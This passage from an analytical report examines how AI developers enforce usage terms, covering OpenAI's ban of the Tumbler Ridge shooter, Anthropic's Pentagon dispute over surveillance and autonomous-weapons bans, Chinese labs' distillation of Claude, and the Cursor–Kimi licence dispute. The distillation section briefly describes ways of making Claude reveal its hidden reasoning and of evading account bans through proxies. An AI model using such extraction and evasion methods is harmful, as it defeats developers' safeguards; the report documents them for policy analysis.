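Some banned groups come back. In October 2024, OpenAI described a Russian operation it called "Stop News". A year later, in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the company reported that it had banned the group again, this time for content aimed at Africa and the UK. The operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding people who used several models. A ban by one company sets them back less than it would someone who depends on ChatGPT.

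According to a summary by Goargula AI News (2026), Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for misuse in cyberattacks. Of these, 560 had used Claude to write malware. The share of these users that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the next six. Because the study covered only banned accounts, it can't show whether attackers became more dangerous or Anthropic became better at catching the dangerous ones.

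### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. At least 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

The early steps of OpenAI's process had worked as the company intended. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it.

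OpenAI made the second decision deliberately. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the chats described gun violence and that staff argued over whether to contact Canadian law enforcement. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database adds that OpenAI's leaders decided against it, concluding that the chats didn't meet the company's test of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

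The ban therefore ended Van Rootselaar's access to one account and alerted nobody outside OpenAI. She got past the company's system for recognising banned users who return, and used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI found this account only after the police had released her name, and then shared it with the police.

Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack. Deciding when to call the police is also harder than deciding when to close an account, because a false alarm can send officers to an innocent person's home. Imagine a service with 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its software flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else. Reviewers then have to find those nine among about 10,000 innocent people, many of whom will have written something alarming.

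Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*. If so, that was a bad reason not to report this case, though OpenAI may have been right that it would then have had to report thousands.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had started to revise its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the attack. It had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, a user may qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June.

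If OpenAI adopted the new criteria before the attack, it could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned, and Van Rootselaar's would apparently have met them. The letter doesn't mention any such review. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. It would have been sensible to do this when the criteria changed.

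Other changes came after political pressure. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Canadian ministers left a 24 February meeting with OpenAI disappointed, and that the justice minister threatened new legislation. In O'Leary's letter two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems should be. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC reports that Solomon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. In April, Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

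OpenAI also promised to be open about its reports to the police. Its figures for the first half of 2026 show that it received 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. They don't include how many users OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative, so outsiders can't use them to check whether the looser criteria led to more referrals.

The conversations stayed private for most of the year. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting users' chats, but it also had an interest in keeping these from people who were about to sue it. In early December, a California judge ordered their release in the lawsuits against the company (CP24, *U.S.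 judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Once they are released, people outside the case will be able to judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable.

### Plenty of bans, few measurements

Prediction 3, that enforcement comes mainly after outsiders expose a violation, fits the evidence on account bans poorly. Journalists and regulators can't have prompted more than a tiny fraction of 1.45 million bans. OpenAI found the fake think tank before anyone had reported on it, and banned Van Rootselaar eight months before the public heard of her. The prediction better describes what companies do beyond banning people. OpenAI says it had already changed its criteria for referrals, but it made most of its specific commitments to Canada after ministers complained.

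Prediction 2, following Meyer and Rowan, was that developers inspect little and disclose little. The first half looks wrong for Anthropic and OpenAI, which both run automated detection, pay people to review the results and investigate some groups in depth. The second half holds up well, because both companies publish few measurements of the results. Anthropic's totals have no breakdown by rule and no estimate of what it missed, and OpenAI's main page has no total for bans.

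The evidence gives some support to Prediction 6, that enforcement doesn't measurably reduce the harm, but doesn't establish it. Stop News returned, some groups now spread their work across several models, and a banned user opened a second account and later killed eight people. These cases all came to light because the ban failed. If a small-time fraudster lost an account and gave up, Anthropic's total of 1.45 million bans would include that ban but wouldn't show that it had worked. Developers could learn more by tracking how many banned users return and how soon. OpenAI already has a system that looks for returning users, so it could publish at least a minimum figure for how many there are.

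## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift two limits in its usage policy on what the US military could do with Claude, although it wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer. The government then labelled the company a security risk and told federal agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with it.

### From contract to ultimatum

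US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the terms of use, which neither side disputes. Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than the public. By January 2026 this policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision.

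The Pentagon accepted these limits for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make decisions about killing. On surveillance, he argued that existing law wasn't written with AI in mind. For example, an official may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and compile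 a file on each person.

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept it. If Anthropic refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its usage limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

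Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

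### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Defence procurement law | Supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest act covered | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
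| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation set aside | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled them illegal in August. She reasoned that the procurement law was aimed at hidden sabotage, which doesn't include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

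In April, the other court, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it reviewed it, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained", according to the news site MeriTalk. In its final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the decision and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

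Katsas reasoned from the statute's wording that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, and that a refusal denies the user a function. The law covers "any person" who might do this and doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour again with each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever.

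The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Extracts in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show that it relied heavily on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI for years, and the Pentagon had kept buying from it and negotiating with it. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term.

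Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deceit, so the law was never meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

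The dissent's argument is stronger. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading almost any of them could be a supply chain risk. Some of the majority's worries apply to AI in general. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

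The Pentagon's supporters do have a reasonable point about dependence. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander planning a mission needs to know whether the software will do what the mission requires. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by buying from another vendor. Judge Lin said it was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

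On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

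### Whether the limits could stop anything

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has accepted that Anthropic's restrictions can deny functions to the military. It notes that restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. The restrictions therefore appear to be more than a formality.

But those restrictions were built into the model. Judge Lin describes only one such incident, which did not involve weapons or surveillance. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

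Judge Lin found that Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work, including the two bans it refused to drop, was "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. The version of Claude for national security customers includes a program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic also can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It could still train a future version to refuse targeting work, but the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and would have a good chance of noticing.

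The majority was right that Anthropic could deny functions to the military, but the examples the majority gave don't show that the disputed clauses ever did so. In practice, Anthropic was in a similar position to a developer whose model people have downloaded.

Anthropic had one other source of information, its business partners. In January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, which Bot Mutiny summarises, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the use of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael cited the episode as a reason for distrust. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Anthropic took no action, so the episode isn't an example of enforcement.

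The best evidence that the bans mattered is that the Pentagon fought so hard to remove them. If officials had expected to ignore a clause that nobody could check, they would have had little reason to negotiate over it for three months. Government lawyers and contractors read contracts, and a known breach would have given Anthropic grounds to complain or sue. Michael also objected that officials might have to phone Anthropic for permission during an operation. Still, some of the resistance was probably about principle. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and a secretary of war might object to such a clause even if it never affected an operation.

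### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use two years earlier, but it said it shared Anthropic's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and to AI directing autonomous weapons.

The extracts OpenAI published were less strict than that suggests. They allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. They barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The surveillance limits were tied largely to existing law. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

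The difference matters most if the rules change. If the Pentagon stopped requiring a human to approve each strike by a certain type of drone, OpenAI's published limit would no longer cover that drone unless another law or regulation still required approval. Anthropic's ban would still apply because it didn't depend on Pentagon policy. Amodei similarly worried that the law allowed too much surveillance.

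OpenAI put more weight on technical safeguards. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI can observe and block more than Anthropic could, and a weaker clause with some inspection might constrain the Pentagon more than a stronger one without any. But OpenAI hasn't published figures on what its filters have blocked in classified work, and outsiders can't test the filters.

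In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about their deal "just straight up lies". This is close to an accusation of decoupling, though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic was unusual in refusing, and the Pentagon had good reason to think it could replace Claude. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In June, a presidential memo had barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military relies on unless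 the government approves. That limits how any supplier, including OpenAI, can enforce its terms.

### Conviction or display

Anthropic risked large losses by refusing the Pentagon's demands, which is strong evidence that its usage limits were not a formality. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, and this was the smaller part of what it put at risk. The company told Judge Lin that if the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers wrote to the company with concerns. Hegseth had described the punishment two days before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew what it was risking.

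OpenAI's deal strengthens this argument because it suggests that a developer could keep public red lines, accept "all lawful" wording and still have the contract. If Anthropic had wanted the appearance of a limit, a similar agreement would have achieved that with far less harm to the company. The Pentagon might not have offered Anthropic the same terms, and Amodei claimed in his memo that the administration disliked the company for political reasons. But the draft that Michael called "very close" suggests that some compromise was available.

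There are also reasons for doubt. Anthropic had already relaxed most of its rules for the Pentagon and then offered to drop most of the rest. The two it kept were the easiest to defend in public, since few Americans want a computer to spy on them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers and 149 former judges all supported Anthropic in court. Support from rivals' staff is valuable to a company that competes for researchers who worry about AI. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for "public relations", though he was not a neutral observer.

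The actual cost is also uncertain. Judge Lin blocked most of the measures within four weeks, but the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), while the government pointed to reports that the company's revenue grew that spring. By April the White House was also discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Amodei may have guessed that the courts would stop the harshest measures, since Hegseth's order to contractors had so little legal basis that the government later stopped defending it.

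How far Anthropic was penalised for the clauses themselves depends on which court was right about the government's motive. If the appeals court was right, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it wouldn't sign, so the penalty resulted from keeping the two bans. If Judge Lin was right, the penalty was mostly for speaking out, and Anthropic might have lost little more than the contract by refusing quietly. Speaking out also wins approval, so her ruling, although much more favourable to Anthropic, leaves more room for the sceptical reading.

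Even so, a desire for publicity doesn't seem to explain the whole episode, since Anthropic could have won plenty of praise by objecting loudly and then accepting a compromise before the deadline. The more serious doubt is whether the bans worked. Anthropic seems to have meant them, but it couldn't have checked whether the Pentagon obeyed them, and the Pentagon has since given most of the work to other suppliers.

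### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's dispute with a military customer was more typical. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

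Microsoft could cut the unit off because it owned the servers, whereas Anthropic couldn't have shut off a model the Pentagon had already installed. But Microsoft said it had reviewed business records and not the customer's data, and it acted only after journalists had told it where to look. Microsoft also kept its other work for the ministry, so it gave up much less than Anthropic risked.

### Clauses that held and clauses that gave way

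Prediction 3, that enforcement comes mainly after outsiders expose a violation, fits Microsoft's withdrawal very well but Anthropic's dispute badly. Nobody had exposed a breach of Anthropic's two bans, and the outside pressure came from a customer who wanted them removed. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because refusing to delete a clause is different from catching someone who breaks it.

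The dispute is the strongest evidence so far against Prediction 5, that developers rewrite or drop a clause when it becomes costly. Anthropic kept two bans despite an explicit threat to its business. The prediction still holds for most of the other restrictions, which Anthropic removed or offered to remove as the Pentagon asked for more. A strict test would also require Anthropic to have applied the two bans, which it could not do without seeing how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI's contract also gives the prediction some support, since the published limits gave the Pentagon most of the freedom it had demanded.

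Anthropic's refusal also counts against Prediction 4, that developers put their own interests first, because it risked revenue for the sake of safety clauses. It doesn't show whether Anthropic enforces its commercial clauses even more strictly. Prediction 2, that there is little inspection, holds in that Anthropic inspected nothing, but it couldn't inspect classified systems once it had agreed to supply them. The case can't test Prediction 1, about similar texts, because Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with the same customer under heavy pressure. Testing Prediction 6, that enforcement doesn't reduce the harm, would require knowing what the Pentagon does with its new suppliers' models, which is secret.

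## Clauses that protect the developer's business

Prediction 4 is that developers enforce commercial clauses, such as the ban on copying, more than safety clauses. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms by copying Claude. At the time, it was also risking billions of dollars to keep two safety clauses in its terms for the Pentagon.

### What the clauses forbid

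The most disputed commercial clause forbids customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. Engineers call this kind of training distillation. A company might send a strong model thousands of coding problems, save the answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. This is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions. Stanford made Alpaca in a similar way, using an OpenAI model.

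Regional exclusions keep a model from customers in certain countries. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that from 12 November the policy explicitly covers any business controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations in an unsupported region. A Singapore firm whose Shanghai owner holds 60 per cent therefore can't use Claude, even if all its staff work in Singapore. The exclusion costs Anthropic sales, but it denies Claude to some of its main competitors.

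Under Meta's Llama licences, a business whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. From Llama 3 onwards, products built on the model must also credit it. Meta isn't known to have sued anyone over either clause, although it could easily identify companies large enough to need the separate licence.

### Accusations against Chinese developers

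OpenAI began complaining privately about distillation soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. Seetharaman and Arámburo quote a passage in which OpenAI says accounts linked to DeepSeek employees got round its access restrictions through third-party routers.

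Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. Its September threat report covered more companies and much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
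|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total |

The totals cover different lengths of time and include only what Anthropic noticed, so the increases may partly reflect better detection.

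Many of the requests were meant to extract the reasoning Claude produces before it answers. A model can learn more from the steps of a solution than from the answer alone, and Anthropic tries to hide those steps. Anthropic says that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to each request, then used the results to help train its Qwen models. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and based a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

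Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, returned the answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also says one of these customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person without knowing that it was going to an American company.

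Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence, which includes internet addresses and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An advisory about distillation, issued by the NSA and two other US agencies on 8 September, gives Anthropic's accusations some support. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies the advisory named, five of which Anthropic has also accused. But the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same American developers, and TechRadar notes that the Chinese embassy had denied earlier accusations.

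It is also unclear how much distillation helped the Chinese companies. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called it the core of the companies' development strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. A count of exchanges shows how heavily a laboratory used Claude, but not how much its own model improved as a result.

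### Bans, countermeasures and appeals to government

Anthropic bans the accounts it links to distillation, but the laboratories can get new ones. They buy access from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

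Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic also complained to US senators about Alibaba in June. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's letter reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic later gave a total of 151 million for May to July. If the first count was complete, at least 122 million of those came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily use of Claude after the period in the letter or Anthropic's first count missed a great many exchanges, and neither possibility suggests that bans were working well.

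Changes to the product may have worked better. Claude now gives customers only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training other models. Since Fable 5.1, new accounts that connect their own software to Claude can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to trick it into revealing its full reasoning. Anthropic can also make suspicious users verify their identity. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, but then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. The safeguards protected Anthropic's business in this case, though partly because Zhipu copied a competitor instead.

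Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic cited distillation in July when it urged tighter export controls. The White House had already accused China in April of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The US government has mostly issued warnings. As of mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China recommended penalising illicit extraction. That month *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress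 to pass a bill against model theft.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have sued a Chinese laboratory over distillation. They would struggle to collect damages in China, and it is uncertain whether a court would uphold their terms.

### Whether developers should forbid distillation

Mark Zuckerberg defended distillation in the essay Meta published with Muse Glimmer in August 2026. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes his call to "protect the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". He also argued that the United States couldn't lead in AI if it restricted itself in this way.

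Meta's contract for the hosted Muse Spark model forbids customers to train competing models on its output, a form of distillation. In defending distillation, Zuckerberg may only have meant that governments shouldn't ban it, which would still leave companies free to ban it by contract. But Meta's ban is hard to reconcile with a general principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.

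Another objection is that American developers trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Fortune (2026) asked how to distinguish theft from standard industry practice. The Chinese laboratories' alleged use of stolen cards and false identities is much easier to condemn than distillation itself.

Anthropic defends its ban as a safety measure, arguing that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and can spread freely if its developer releases the weights. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, because better general reasoning helps with most tasks.

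Bans on distillation usually apply to *competing* models, even those carefully trained to refuse dangerous requests. The direct loss from distillation falls mainly on the developer, while people who use the cheaper copy may benefit. Safety may be a real reason for enforcing these bans, but their wording suggests that their main purpose is commercial.

### Cursor and Kimi

Moonshot also had a dispute over credit for a model. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company that makes the popular AI coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation.

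BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot's staff also tested Composer 2's tokenizer themselves and found it identical to Kimi's. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into pieces for the model. They then publicly questioned one of Cursor's founders about the licence and payment.

Kimi K2.5's licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts Cursor's revenue at more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is over eight times the revenue threshold.

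The dispute ended without a known penalty. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot employees deleted their accusations, and the company's official account described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Cursor also based its next model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

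A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so Cursor may not have broken any rule. It is unclear from the two companies' statements whether the agreement removed the duty to display Kimi's name. If Moonshot was earning money through Fireworks, it had little reason to punish a large customer over a missing label. Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K3 protects its revenue more directly.

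The naming rule could also have helped Cursor's customers, who might want to know whose model is handling their code. The House Homeland Security Committee, which obtained documents and briefings from Anysphere, found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track. Moonshot's licence would have made this use obvious, although Moonshot presumably wrote the rule for publicity.

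### Comparing commercial and safety enforcement

The table below pairs a commercial clause with a safety clause, once for hosted models and once for open-weight models, so that the developer's ability to monitor users is roughly equal within each pair.

| Clause and case | Detection | Sanction | Speed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, hosted: distillation ban, Alibaba | Filters and links between accounts | Account bans | Weeks, but the campaign continued into July | Anthropic named Alibaba and published totals |
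| Safety, hosted: fraud ban, dating apps | Anthropic's investigation; method not fully explained | Account bans; details sent to Apple, Google and other AI developers | At least two weeks of use; date of bans not given | Anthropic named apps but not the studio |
| Commercial, open-weight: naming duty, Cursor | Users' discovery and Moonshot's test | Public criticism, later deleted | Soon after release | Both companies made statements |
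| Safety, open-weight: Llama's military ban, ChatBIT | Researchers' own published paper | None known | More than four months before Meta's statement | Meta commented to Reuters |

In the dating-app case, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas while advertising its service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, roughly a fifth of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over a similar period. This scale makes the case a fairer comparison with distillation than a single scam message would be.

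Anthropic banned accounts in both cases, but publicly named only the companies behind the distillation. It also described several changes to Claude intended to prevent distillation, but no similar change in response to the dating apps. It did give Apple and Google the names of the apps' publishers, and removal from the app stores would probably hurt the studio more than bad publicity.

The other pair also fits Prediction 4, but the targets were very different. Moonshot could pressure Cursor through public posts because Cursor wanted to keep its customers' trust. Meta had no such influence over Chinese military researchers.

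Distillation may also be easier to detect than most harmful uses because it needs so many requests. Moonshot spread the requests it forwarded over 5,380 accounts, so each averaged fewer than six a day. No single account would have stood out by volume, but Anthropic could look for links between accounts. A lone user who asks for help with a poisoning may need only one answer, so a filter can check only the wording of the request.

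The wording of a clause may not be enough to show why a developer enforced it. Anthropic's biology filter largely allowed two projects on toxins because the same research could lead to medicines or weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts involved for using Claude from an unsupported region. It more likely relied on that rule because it could prove the violation than because it cared more about its sales territory than about biological weapons.

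Anthropic often blocks requests that it recognises as involving dangerous biology instead of waiting to ban the user. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on stronger ones blocked such work. The researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Counts of banned accounts don't include blocked requests, so they understate how much Anthropic does to enforce its safety rules.

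### How far self-interest explains enforcement

The evidence modestly supports Prediction 4. Anthropic did more about distillation than about the dating-app fraud. It named its rivals, changed its product and asked for government action. But six of the seven kinds of misuse in its September report concern safety, and its biology filters are a serious effort to enforce a safety rule. Meta's limit on very large companies is a commercial clause, yet there is no known case of Meta enforcing it. Developers don't publish a breakdown of bans by rule, so we can't tell which kind of clause they enforce more often.

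Anthropic searched for the distillation campaigns itself and published what it found, which is evidence against Prediction 2 (little inspection) and Prediction 3 (outside trigger). The Kimi dispute fits Prediction 3 better, since users spotted Kimi's name and pressed Cursor to explain. The evidence fits Prediction 5, that developers loosen their terms when they become costly, poorly, because Anthropic spelled out its regional exclusion in more detail despite the lost sales and Moonshot made its commercial terms stricter.

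Prediction 6, that enforcement doesn't measurably reduce the harm, has some support even though Anthropic had a strong financial reason to succeed. The laboratories replaced banned accounts, and the exchanges Anthropic counted rose into the hundreds of millions. Zhipu's retreat from Fable suggests that technical barriers can protect a particular model, but not that they reduce distillation overall. These cases can't test Prediction 1, about similar texts, because they show how a few developers enforce the clauses, not how widely the clauses appear.

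## Usage terms in court and in statute

Anthropic complained about Alibaba to senators and the public but isn't known to have sued, perhaps because it could lose. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that US courts would probably refuse to enforce many of the terms that AI developers attach to their models. But developers also use those terms to defend themselves when somebody sues them.

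### What a developer owns

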